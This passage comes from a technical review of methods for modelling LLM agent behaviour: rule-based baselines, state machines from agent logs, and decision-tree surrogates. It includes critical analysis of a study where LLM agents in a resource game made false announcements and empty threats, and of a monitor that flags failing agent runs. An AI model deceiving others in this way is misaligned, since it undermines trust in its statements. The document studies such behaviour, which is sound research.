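| Announcements | Agents surviving | 65% | 35% |
| Announcements | Attacks per run | 303 | 334 |
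| Truthfulness record | Runs in which the biosphere ran out | 13% | 0% |
| Permission to lie, no truthfulness record | Agents surviving | 26% | 40% |
| Permission to lie | False announcements | 44% | 65% |
| Number of brown blocks left, starting from 10,000 | Brown blocks left at the end | 73% | 57% |

When agents could see their neighbours' blocks, they also made nearly three times as many attacks, but about twice as many runs ended with several agents alive and some biosphere left. With announcements, more populations lasted to the end but fewer individuals survived. The survival figures seem to include agents still in play when the biosphere ran out, since average survival without information on neighbours was 55 percent even though 39 of 48 runs ended in extinction.

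Some of the reported results conflict. With announcements on, 40, 46, 54 and 61 percent of the biosphere remained under the four combinations of lying permission and truthfulness record. These figures average 50 percent, but the overall figure for announcements is 42 percent. According to the abstract, information about the biosphere reduced depletion, but agents that started with 10,000 brown blocks used up more of them when they had this information.

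### How the matching works

For each prompt condition, Bhandary and colleagues compared the LLM agents with the randomly sampled rule-based populations, using two numbers. The first is the average percentage error over four time series, one for each colour of block. The second is the difference in attacks per agent per turn. A perfect match would score zero on both, so the distance from a perfect match is

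distance = √(resource error² + attack difference²)

Bhandary and colleagues kept the closest 1 percent of the rule-based runs and examined the preferences that produced them. For runs starting with 10,000 brown blocks, the three attack preferences clustered around particular values. The selected populations reproduced broad trends in resources and attack rates, but not the effects of the different prompts. They warn that matching the totals does not mean the rules capture those effects.

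The choice of units can change which rule sets count as close. Suppose one rule set has a resource error of 30 percent and an attack-rate error of 0.4, while another has errors of 45 percent and 0.05. If the resource error is a fraction, their distances are 0.50 and 0.45, so the second is closer. If it is a percentage, the distances are about 30 and 45, so the first is closer and the attack rate hardly matters. Yet an attack-rate error of 0.4 is very large, since the LLM agents made 334 attacks per run with announcements, or about 0.42 per agent per turn over a full game. A population that almost never attacked could have an error of that size.

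Percentage errors also exaggerate gaps between small numbers. If the LLM agents have 100 brown blocks left and the rule-based agents have 300, the error is 200 percent, although the gap is only 2 percent of the original 10,000.

### What the closest 1 percent can show

Being in the closest 1 percent doesn't show how well a rule set fits, because it is only a rank. Selecting the closest 1 percent of 10,000 sampled rule sets always gives 100 matches, whether their errors are 2 percent or 60 percent. This would be true even if the LLM agents behaved like no rule in the sample.

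For the same reason, the clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. If aggressiveness affects the number of attacks, selecting runs with a certain number of attacks also selects a certain range of aggressiveness. The clustering therefore shows that the totals carry information about that preference in rule-based populations, but not that the LLM agents have such a preference.

Random sampling also covers ten preferences very thinly. If each preference is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the best rule set has no values near either end, the chance that a random rule set comes within 0.1 of it on all ten is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. In a sample of realistic size, the closest runs will therefore almost certainly differ widely from the best rule set on some preferences.

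*No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* (2021) compares this way of fitting simulations, known as rejection approximate Bayesian computation, with eight other methods. The recommended check is parameter recovery, as in the bandit studies. About half of the agent-based models in the comparison had at least one parameter that could not be identified from the data.

This check would need no new simulations in the resource game. Each rule-based run could serve as the target in turn, with the remaining runs as candidates. If the closest 1 percent of candidates did not cluster around the target's known preferences, the clusters found for the LLM agents would be weak evidence of those agents' preferences.

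### Different rules, same totals

Some of the production preferences cannot be recovered, because different values can produce exactly the same behaviour. The agent in the earlier example had preferences of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6 and made 5, 2 and 3 blocks. An agent with preferences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 requests 5, 2 and 3 blocks in the first place, so the two cannot be distinguished however much data is collected.

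The disabled action adds another redundancy. If it does nothing in the rule-based runs either, an agent that puts half of its green blocks into making brown ones is equivalent to an agent that leaves half of them idle. A population that tries to restore the biosphere would then have the same resource curve as one that does not care.

Even when the rules lead to different moves, the totals can be the same. For example, a group of 20 agents averages 8 attacks per turn if every agent attacks with probability 0.4, or if 8 agents always attack and 12 never do. Because all agents in a rule-based run have the same preferences, the baseline represents the first population much more naturally than the second. LLM agents that start with identical prompts could still develop into aggressors and pacifists as their situations diverge. Comparing the distribution of attacks across agents would reveal this.

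### Fitting one condition and predicting another

The rule-based populations miss the effects of announcements, permission to lie and the truthfulness record because the agents have no input for any of these. Choosing new preferences for every condition could imitate the effects, but ten new numbers per condition would describe the changes without explaining them.

A better test would fit the rules to one condition and use them, unadjusted, to predict another. The easiest version changes only the size of the starting biosphere. In the main experiments, neither kind of agent could see how many brown blocks were left, so their behaviour should not depend on that number. A population that uses 5,800 of 10,000 brown blocks should therefore also use 5,800 of 6,000, leaving only 3 percent. A rule set that matched the LLM agents at 10,000 but not at 6,000 would probably have matched chance features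 of particular runs.

Predicting across prompts is harder. A rule set that reproduces the 40 percent extinction rate without announcements must predict the same rate with announcements, but the LLM populations' rate fell to 7 percent. The rules need a way to respond to announcements, such as an eleventh preference, for making red blocks when a neighbour announces an attack. Researchers could fit this preference to runs where the prompt did not permit lying, then test it on runs where the prompt did. If the LLM agents learned to discount false threats, the fitted preference would predict too many red blocks in the runs that permitted lying.

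The rule-based agents should also have the same information as the LLM agents. When the prompt hid the neighbours' blocks, LLM agents had to choose targets blindly, while rule-based agents still compared their neighbours' strength. In a fairer baseline for that condition, rule-based agents would attack a random neighbour. Comparing this baseline with the better-informed version would show how much an attacker's knowledge alone changes the game.

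Testing whether lying emerges, the question in the paper's title, requires another baseline because the rule-based agents make no announcements. Bhandary and colleagues count an announcement as a lie whenever the agent's next action differs from it, even if the agent honestly changed its mind. Suppose an agent flips one coin to decide whether to announce an attack or promise peace, and another to decide whether to attack. It would make an empty threat 25 percent of the time and attack after promising peace another 25 percent, so at least half of its announcements would be false without any intention to deceive. The LLM agents' 44 percent rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence of strategic lying.

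The kinds of lies are more informative. LLM agents broke a promise of peace in only 0.4 to 2 percent of announcements, far less often than the coin-flipping agent. Most of their false announcements were empty threats or attacks on a different target. But broken promises would also be rare if the agents seldom promised peace, so the share of peace promises they broke is the better measure.

### What random traders achieve

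Gode and Sunder used random traders for a different purpose, to show how much of a human market's result remains when the traders have almost no strategy.

Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recounts how this began in a course on program trading that he designed after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a one-line program in which a seller asks for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random price between zero and what the good is worth to it. Twelve copies of this program traded at more variable prices than the students had, but the prices still came close to the $82 to $86 that economic theory predicts. The copies realized about 99 percent of possible gains from trade, as the students had. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain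 the result.

A market with one buyer and one seller shows why random bidding can work. Suppose the good costs the seller 0 and is worth 1 to the buyer. A random bid is higher than a random asking price half the time, so in a single round the buyer and seller realize half of the possible gain on average. If they keep trying until they trade, the chance that they have traded within five rounds is 97 percent.

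With more traders, a buyer who values the good less may get it ahead of one who values it more. Giving priority to the highest bid makes this less likely, and when it does happen, the buyer who gets the good tends to value it nearly as much, so little efficiency is lost. According to Sunder, if all traders bid before each match, expected efficiency stays above about 80 percent even in unfavourable markets.

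Gode and Sunder also changed the rules while keeping the traders equally simple. Prices were erratic when traders were allowed to make losing trades. Banning those trades removed much of the difference between this market and the human one, so human skill cannot explain that part of the difference.

Bhandary and colleagues could do something similar with the rule-based runs that they discarded. The full random sample shows how populations with arbitrary preferences fare in the game. In the final experiment, for example, every LLM population that started with 2,000 brown blocks died out. If nearly all random populations also die out from the same start, we can learn little about GPT-5 mini from that result. If many of them survive, the LLM agents did something unusually destructive.

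But rules that work well for random traders do not guarantee good results for LLM agents. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put 11 buyers and 11 sellers in a market where the efficient outcome was six trades at about $2. Depending on the round, GPT-5.4 agents realized 36 to 67 percent of the possible gains, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 58 to 83 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini agents 79 to 91 percent.

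The main problem was that the agents usually improved on the best offer by only one cent. A round had at most 300 turns, or 50 for each of the six trades, and closing a 50-cent gap one cent at a time takes all 50. GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap had almost vanished, so many rounds ended before agents could make profitable trades.

Random traders do not hold out for a better price, so they might do better here than GPT-5.4. Struski and colleagues did not test them, and Gode and Sunder's 99 percent comes from a market with different rules. Adding random traders to Struski and colleagues' market would show how much of the loss comes from the limit on turns and how much from the LLM agents' bargaining.

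### Replacing a known rule with an LLM

Other researchers start with a classic rule-based model and let an LLM make some or all of the decisions. They often use Schelling's segregation model, in which agents of two types occupy a grid and move when too few of their neighbours are of their own type. Even a mild preference for neighbours of the same type can lead to strongly separated neighbourhoods.

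In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced one part of a single agent's rule with a small Qwen3.5 model, which read short messages from the neighbours and judged which neighbours were similar to that agent. Over 60 steps, the share of satisfied agents followed the same curve as in the original model, with no statistically significant difference. Twenty simulations took 8,917 seconds with the LLM and 2 seconds without it.

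This test could hardly have failed, because the grid held about 320 agents. Even if the LLM agent had been wrong every time, its own satisfaction would have changed the total by only 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers allowed confidence intervals up to 10 points wide. Their preliminary tests of the judgement were much more informative. The two smallest models misclassified messages or got stuck, while the two larger ones made no errors.

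In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced every agent's rule with an LLM in ten classic models, including Schelling's. (The lead author is not the Zhang of the bandit study.) They scored each run by how close its outcomes were to the rule-based model's average, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.898, DeepSeek-V3 0.900 and Qwen3-235B 0.885.

The rule-based model itself scores only 0.911 rather than 1 because chance makes its runs differ, much as an agent's own variation creates a noise ceiling. Most of the LLM agents' shortfall from 1 could therefore also be due to chance. Agents can score above 0.911 if they vary less than the rule, because their runs can then stay closer to its average. In the opinion model, all three LLMs scored at least as well as the rule. The averages also obscure a large gap in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rule-based runs were almost identical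 and the LLM runs were not.

In these comparisons, the LLM received the same observations as the rule it replaced. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) point out in *Too Human to Model* that an LLM agent told to apply fixed criteria to such inputs is little more than a rule-based agent. High agreement may therefore show mainly that the model can carry out a simple rule. Zeng et al. also argue that the value of social simulation lies in simple, explicit rules, and that LLM agents' long conversations can hide what causes a group pattern.

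Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents in Schelling's model a richer description, including moving costs and their own patience. The population reached the same fully segregated state, but at step 18 instead of step 12, a difference that comparing only the final states would not show.

Their more realistic simulation, of Chicago, used DeepSeek-V3 to make decisions for 19,235 simulated households in 781 census tracts. The main measure was the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for both groups to be spread evenly. For Black and White residents, the real value in 2010 was 0.835. After the researchers moved some households at random, the index started at 0.716 and rose to 0.782 with the LLM. A version of Schelling's rule in which households chose the best available destination reached 0.788.

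The LLM and the rule are almost the same by that number, but the number of LLM households moving per step fell from about 1,050 to 250, while the rule-based households kept moving as often as the simulation allowed. The LLM households moved less partly because the harness limited their moves in several ways. When the researchers removed the mobility limits, the index overshot the real values.

Zhang and colleagues also removed racial information from the prompt to test what drove the LLM's decisions. In a smaller area of 218 tracts, the index rose by 0.110 with that information and fell by 0.033 without it. A rule that ignored race could not explain this difference, even if it closely matched the final index.

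## Tool-using agents: state machines built from their action logs

In the games covered so far, agents chose from a short list of moves. An agent that repairs software or handles a refund can run almost any command or write any sentence, so a researcher first has to decide what counts as a move. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces every message in an agent's log to one of a few labels, then builds a state machine from the sequences of labels. This baseline comes entirely from the agent's log, whereas tit for tat starts from a guess about how the agent decides.

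### From messages to activities

Cho and colleagues call each label an activity and assign it by fixed rules. If a message calls a tool, the activity is the tool's name, such as "get_order_details". If the agent types commands instead, the rules sort them into categories such as search and edit. Any other message gets a label for its sender and type, such as "assistant: text". The rules don't use an LLM, so the same log always gives the same labels.

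The labels leave out a lot of detail. In the logs of SWE-agent, a harness in which language models repair software, the rules sort 175 different commands into 7 categories. Every edit gets the same label, whether it fixes the bug or breaks the program. In customer service, the label "assistant: text" covers questions, refusals and apologies.

### Merging by last activity

Suppose a log contains two runs:

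- ask, search, edit, test
- ask, search, edit, search, edit, test

Cho and colleagues first build a prefix tree, a branching diagram in which runs share a path until they differ. Both runs begin with ask, search and edit. One then goes to test, while the other goes to search, edit and test. The tree therefore has seven nodes plus the start. It reproduces both runs exactly, but it has no loops, and nearly every new run would add a branch.

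The next step merges all nodes that the same activity leads into. The two search nodes become one state, as do the two edit nodes and the two test nodes, so the remaining states are start, ask, search, edit and test. Merging always produces one state per activity plus a start state, because exactly one activity leads into each node other than the start. It also creates loops, since edit can now lead back to search.

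Each state in the merged machine represents only the agent's last activity, so an agent that has just made its first edit is in the same state as one that has just made its tenth. The machine's transitions and their counts are as follows.

| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ask | 2 |
| Ask | Search | 2 |
| Search | Edit | 3 |
| Edit | Test | 2 |
| Edit | Search | 1 |

These counts also give the probability of each next step:

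P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + K)

Here C(q, a) is the number of times activity a followed state q, C(q) is the number of times any activity followed q, and K is the number of different activities. Adding 1 to each count gives unseen transitions a nonzero probability. After an edit, the probability of a test is (2 + 1) / (3 + 4) = 0.43 and that of a search is 0.29. Ask and edit never followed an edit, so each gets 0.14. With these probabilities, the machine is a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

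### Replay fitness and the rare-transition filter

Finally, a filter deletes every transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. The filter deletes the transition from edit to search, which occurred once, because edit also leads to test.

Replay fitness is the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow. The machine follows all four steps of the shorter run, which gives a fitness of 1. In the longer run, it follows ask, search and edit, but the next step requires the deleted transition, so it stops after three of the six steps, for a fitness of 0.5.

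The filter has removed the only difference between the two runs, which is that one agent went back to searching after an edit. In a log of thousands of runs, losing such transitions barely affects average fitness. But someone checking an agent for dangerous behaviour may be looking for something it did only once.

Cho and colleagues' software probably continues replaying a run after a missing transition. When they replaced a tenth of the activities in the SWE-agent logs at random, fitness fell only from 0.999 to 0.818. These runs are typically dozens of steps long, so most would have reached a missing transition early, and fitness would have fallen much further if replay had ended there. If the machine in the example skips the steps it cannot make and stays in the edit state, it also accepts the final test, and the longer run's fitness rises to 0.67. Runs may therefore contain more mismatches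 than their published fitness values would imply under the definition.

### What the machines accept and reject

The twelve datasets contain between 184 and 8,337 runs each and cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and teams of agents. They have 6 to 42 activities, so the machines have 7 to 43 states. Average fitness on runs not used to build the machines was at least 0.997 in every dataset.

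The machine is small because of the labelling. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, an extended version of τ-bench, it has 18 states if each tool has its own label and 6 if all tool calls share a label. An agent that chose its tools at random would produce a machine of the same size, so the small size is not evidence of regular behaviour, though Cho and colleagues treat it as such.

High fitness alone would also mean little, since a machine that allowed every transition would always score 1. Cho and colleagues therefore ran a rough test of how restrictive the machines are. On the datasets they used, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of real runs whose steps had been shuffled.

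Both tests are easy to pass, because a machine rejects any sequence containing even one transition it lacks. The SWE-agent machine has about 51 of the 600 possible transitions, so each step of a random sequence has roughly a 1 in 12 chance of being allowed. The chance that ten steps are all allowed is less than one in a billion.

Shuffled runs have a different weakness, which is that the machine may reject them only because they violate the harness's turn-taking. SWE-agent alternates between a command from the agent and the output of that command, which appears in the log as "user: text". Shuffling nearly always puts two outputs side by side, and the machine has no such transition. A better test would shuffle the agent's actions and leave the outputs in place. The machines rejected fewer runs when the changes were smaller. When Cho and colleagues deleted a single activity from a run, the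 machines accepted between 2 and 39 percent of the altered runs, depending on the dataset.

### Predicting the next step

Across five datasets, the machine's held-out likelihood averaged about 0.52 per step, compared with 0.18 for a model that uses only each activity's overall frequency. RPNI, an older algorithm for learning state machines, reached only 0.09. It is designed to learn from both real and forbidden sequences. Without the forbidden ones, it kept hundreds or thousands of states, most visited too rarely to estimate their probabilities reliably.

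The table shows how often four methods predicted the next activity correctly. Agent Workflow Memory stores typical sequences from successful runs, which covered only 57 to 91 percent of the steps here. The neural network is small and takes up to 50 earlier activities as input.

| Logs | Most common activity | Agent Workflow Memory | State machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 49% | 27% | 66% | 85% |
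| τ²-bench, airline | 31% | 56% | 69% | 80% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 27% | 64% | 73% | 81% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 33% | 20% | 62% | 81% |

The SWE-agent figure of 66 percent overstates how well the machine predicts the agent's choices. About 49 percent of the steps are outputs, which are easy to predict because one follows nearly every command. After an output, the machine has no record of the preceding command, so it always predicts the most common action, an edit. Edits make up about 17 percent of all steps, which accounts for the rest of the 66 percent. The machine therefore predicts only about a third of the agent's choices correctly. If the neural network also gets the outputs right, it correctly predicts about 70 percent of the agent's choices.

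The diagram has the same problem. In the SWE-agent machine, "user: text" leads to most of the actions and each action leads back to it, so a reader cannot see whether the agent tends to edit after searching. Combining each output with the command that produced it would preserve that information.

A longer memory would also help. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a way to check whether a chain needs one, which is to compare a chain that uses only the previous step with one that uses the previous two, penalizing the second for its extra parameters. This check would almost certainly show that the SWE-agent machine needs a longer memory. Knowing the previous activity leaves 1.06 bits of uncertainty about the next, and knowing the previous two leaves 0.80, which is a large gain over tens of thousands of steps.

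Cho and colleagues also gave the state machine's probabilities to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to predict the next activity. The LLM did better with these probabilities than with Agent Workflow Memory on all eight datasets tested. On the shop tasks, it was right 65 percent of the time when given a short list of likely next steps and 52 percent when given the whole diagram. The machine's most probable transition was correct 73 percent of the time on a larger set of steps from the same tasks, so the LLM probably added errors.

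### Predicting failure

The usual measure for failure prediction is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Replay fitness has an AUROC of about 0.5, because the state machine can follow successful and failed runs equally well.

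Cho and colleagues therefore recorded how often each run visited each state, how long its messages in that state were, how many errors those messages contained, and how improbable the run's transitions were. A classifier made of many small decision trees combined these measurements into a risk score. On held-out runs, the score's AUROC was 0.94 for the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, 0.80 for SWE-agent and 0.70 for SWE-smith, a synthetic coding dataset.

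In the SWE-agent logs, the transitions help little in distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. A score based only on whether a run's transitions are more typical of successes or failures reached 0.63, while the features recorded at each state reached 0.81. Those features, such as message lengths and errors, are not part of the state machine, which only sorts them by activity. But on SWE-smith, transitions alone did as well as the recorded features, at 0.72.

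The online article version of *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that 94.8 percent of successful SWE-agent runs reached the submit state, compared with 55.7 percent of failed ones. This difference accounts for much of the SWE-agent result, since whether a run submitted its work is enough to separate successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.70. But submission is known only at the end, and a warning is more useful while the agent is still working. Halfway through a run, the recorded features gave an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for simple statistics about the run.

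Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops a run when the agent revisits the same states too often. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5 percent of failing runs, on average about a third of the way through. Of the runs it stopped, 85.9 percent were failures, compared with 84.3 percent of all runs. These figures imply that the monitor also stopped about 84 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, so it was little better than stopping every run. A stricter threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 11 percent of failures.

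### One machine for four models

The τ²-bench logs come from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet working on the same tasks. One state machine built from all four models' runs replays the runs of each model with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues conclude that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does.

The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because the pooled machine contains nearly every transition that any of the four models made. If one model always searches before editing and another always edits before searching, a machine built from both allows either order and replays both perfectly. Four very different models could therefore also have produced a score of 1.000.

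Machines built from a single model's runs are a better test. They replayed the other models' runs with an average fitness of 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on the shop tasks and 0.990 on the telecom tasks, so the models share most of their transitions. But the harness guarantees many of these transitions, such as the one from a tool call to its output. The airline machine also has a state, almost certainly the tool output, that leads to 15 of the 17 activities. Because the machine allows nearly any tool after an output, it would probably accept an agent that changes a booking before looking it up. Two models can therefore fit such a machine equally well and still make different decisions.

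The experiment also used only one harness, so it cannot compare the harness's influence with the model's. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) exam​ines 143,209 coding runs in which both varied. The harness affected how a model edits. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37 percent of its edits with the built-in editing tool in a harness like SWE-agent, and 92 percent in Claude Code.

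Agents with different models still behaved differently when they used the same harness. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that had the same harness and solved nearly the same share of tasks, using six measures that included the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests. In 97 percent of pairs, the agents differed reliably on at least three measures. When they compared two halves of one agent's runs, they found this many differences less than 1 percent of the time, so random variation cannot explain the differences between agents.

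In a case from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), two models in the SWE-agent harness fixed the same bug with nearly identical changes. DeepSeek-V3 edited the file once and submitted it without checking the change. A state machine built from both models' logs that allowed this route would also allow longer routes with tests, and would not show which model took which route.

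Transition probabilities can distinguish agents whose state machines have the same diagram. If one agent runs tests after 90 percent of its edits and another after 10 percent, their diagrams have the same arrows but very different probabilities. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, found that moving from one file read to another made up 60 percent of Claude 4's transitions, five times the baseline rate. A classifier using such patterns identified the correct agent for 86 percent of unseen runs, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

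Some of those agents ran in different harnesses, which makes them easier to tell apart. Badertdinov and Golubev avoided this by matching 107 agents in a single harness across two separate sets of software projects. They matched 85.5 percent correctly using average profiles, such as how often an agent reads files or switches between kinds of action. But the agents had not all done the same tasks, so the profiles may partly reflect the tasks.

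Oderinwale also measured how much the mix of actions differs between agents, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.53 for the same model in two harnesses and 0.52 for models of the same family from different generations. The harness figure comes from one model, Claude 3.5, and is no reason to think that the harness generally matters more.

A state machine also tells us more about the model when the harness leaves more decisions to the model. One of Claude 3.5's two harnesses, Agentless, takes the model through a fixed procedure of 13 steps, so a state machine built from those logs mostly describes the procedure. In SWE-agent, the model chooses each command itself, so the transition probabilities carry more information about its decisions.

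Even when two models follow the same path, it may be a sign of failure in one and normal in the other. On the airline tasks, Cho and colleagues' failure predictors had an average AUROC of 0.93 when trained and tested on the same model, but 0.77 when trained on one model and tested on another. For one pair of models, the AUROC was only 0.56, close to guessing.

### Letting an LLM choose the labels

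The choice of labels can also make a fixed rule look random. Suppose a coding agent always edits again after a failed test and submits after a passed one, and half of its tests fail. If all tests share one label, the chain shows the agent moving from test to edit half the time and from test to submit the other half. With separate labels for passed and failed tests, the chain shows that the agent always edits after a failure and submits after a pass.

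Fixed rules can make such distinctions only if a researcher thinks of them in advance. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to find the categories instead. The LLM reads the logs, proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the outputs, and merges categories that mean the same thing. It then gives every step in each run two labels, one for the action and one for the output.

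The Alergia algorithm then builds a prefix tree from the labelled runs and merges nodes only if the runs continue similarly after them. Two steps with the same label can stay in separate states if the agent tends to continue differently after each. A state in the resulting Markov chain can therefore encode more than the last activity, and the paired labels avoid the hub in the SWE-agent machine.

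The same idea works for conversations. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), an LLM writes labels such as "request confirmation" and "confirm completion" and gives the same label to replies that differ only in wording. Cho and colleagues' rules would label both requests for confirmation and confirmations of completion "assistant: text".

But the explanation now depends on how an LLM interprets the log. In ATLAS, the output labels partly describe how useful an output was, and the LLM is given the whole run when it assigns them. It may label an output as useful because the agent later succeeded. The chain would then show useful outputs leading to success, even if nothing at that step distinguished them from other outputs. Hiding the later steps from the LLM while it labels the earlier ones would prevent this.

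Another LLM might also choose different labels. When Badertdinov and Golubev gave six LLMs a fixed list of operations, such as reading a file or running a test, at least five of them agreed on 94 percent of 500 actions. But Oderinwale found almost no agreement between LLMs from different families when they classified coding runs from a prompt. Labels for concrete operations therefore seem more reliable than broader judgements about what an agent is doing. Researchers could check a chain by having a second LLM label the same logs from scratch and seeing whether the main branches and loops remain.

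## Decision trees trained to imitate a policy

A state machine like Cho and colleagues' shows which kinds of action tend to follow one another, but not what in the agent's situation led to a particular choice. A decision tree can base each choice on the situation. In a spacecraft-landing game, for example, a tree might check whether the craft is falling too fast, then whether it is tilting, and then select an engine to fire. A tree trained to imitate an agent is a surrogate that can also do the task by itself.

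Researchers have mostly trained such trees to imitate neural networks that learned through reinforcement learning to play video games or control simulated machines. Sometimes the trees imitate hand-written rules instead. No published study appears to have trained a readable tree in this way to imitate an LLM agent.

### How DAgger works

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, records the policy's states and actions and fits a tree to them. The tree can agree with the policy on most recorded steps but match few complete runs. If it agrees on 95 percent of steps and its errors are independent, it matches all of a 40-step run with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. When errors are not independent, this figure can fall to 0 if the tree gets the same two steps wrong in every run, or rise to 95 percent if all its errors fall in one run out of 20.

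When the tree acts by itself, one mistake can also take it to a state the policy never visited, so the tree has no examples of what to do there. In the worst case, every later action is wrong too. A tree with a 5 percent error rate would then make about 23 mistakes in 40 steps on average, rather than 2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to deal with this problem. It works as follows when applied to a tree.

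1. Run the policy and record each state with the action the policy took.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Let the tree do the task and note the states it reaches.
4. Ask the policy what it would have done in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to the record, fit a new tree to all of it, and return to step 3.

After several rounds, the researcher keeps the tree that does best in a separate test.

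Suppose a policy always keeps the spacecraft upright. Its runs contain no examples of a badly tilted craft, so the first tree may fail as soon as it lets the craft tip over. The next round's record includes those tilted states and the engines the policy would have fired to recover.

Ross and colleagues analyse how much more cost a tree incurs over T steps than the policy it imitates, when each step costs between 0 and 1. With behavioural cloning, this extra cost can grow as T²ε, where ε is the tree's error rate on states the policy visits. DAgger instead tries to reduce the error rate on states the tree itself reaches. If ε is that rate, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the policy takes over afterwards. This u is small if the policy can recover quickly from a mistake, but it can be as large as T if one mistake crashes the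 craft, and then the bound is no better than T²ε. DAgger also cannot produce a good imitation if no tree of the permitted size can imitate the policy well.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear rules and tiny neural networks, to imitate larger networks. DAgger worked better than behavioural cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots. Even with the best imitation method, the small policies on average got less reward than the networks they imitated on the simulated robots and on Atari games.

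DAgger is designed to produce a tree that performs well, which is slightly different from one that explains the policy well. A small tree can distinguish only a few situations, and DAgger uses some of that capacity for states the original policy never reaches. A researcher who wants to explain the policy's normal behaviour should therefore also measure agreement on the policy's own runs.

### Agreement and earned reward

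In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used behavioural cloning to imitate networks trained with three reinforcement-learning methods, DQN, PPO and A2C. They compared decision trees with two other surrogates, logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the state's features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression calculates a single weighted sum and rounds it to the number of an action. The table shows each surrogate's reward as a percentage of the original network's. It omits A2C on the two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, because those networks always took the same action.

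| Task and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87 | 42 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74 | 64 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 99 | 91 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 103 | 107 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 46 | 198 | −1,471 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 82 | 99 | −258 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55 | 45 | −599 |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action numbers as a scale. In LunarLander, 0 means doing nothing, 1 means firing the left engine and 2 means firing the main engine. If the evidence is evenly split between doing nothing and firing the main engine, the surrogate averages 0 and 2 to get 1, and fires the left engine.

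A surrogate can match a network's actions more often than another surrogate and still earn less reward. On LunarLander, the tree chose the same action as the DQN in 78 percent of states and logistic regression did so in 73 percent, yet the tree earned less than half of the DQN's reward and logistic regression earned almost twice the DQN's reward. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure. That makes sense for choosing a replacement, but a surrogate that earns twice the reward describes the network poorly, because a surrogate that lands well cannot show why the network lands badly when it does.

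Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, train a linear surrogate to imitate a policy, giving more weight to mismatches on choices that matter more. They measure how much a choice matters using the action's advantage, which is how much more reward it is expected to bring than the policy's average choice in the same state. This gave higher and more consistent rewards than imitation alone on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, but imitation alone was enough on a task where small errors did little harm.

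The method was also applied to a trading policy built from large collections of decision trees. The resulting surrogate buys when there is more volume at the best buying price than at the best selling price, and sells when there is less. This rule is easy to understand and made money in a simulation without transaction costs. But it uses only two features, whereas the original policy gave high importance to most of its features. The rule may therefore summarize what the policy does without describing how it decides.

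### Size and readability

A tree can be too large to read even though each of its questions is simple. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with up to 15 levels contained about 1,800 questions per agent, and trees with up to 20 levels contained about 4,200. A person could check one decision in the smaller tree by answering at most 15 questions, but could hardly understand the whole policy.

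Kohler and colleagues measured these two kinds of readability separately, using the time a computer takes to calculate one action and the size of the whole program. Trees calculated actions faster than neural networks, but a compact network could be smaller than a tree. The best compromise between reward and readability was a small network on LunarLander and a tree on the Atari game Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong.

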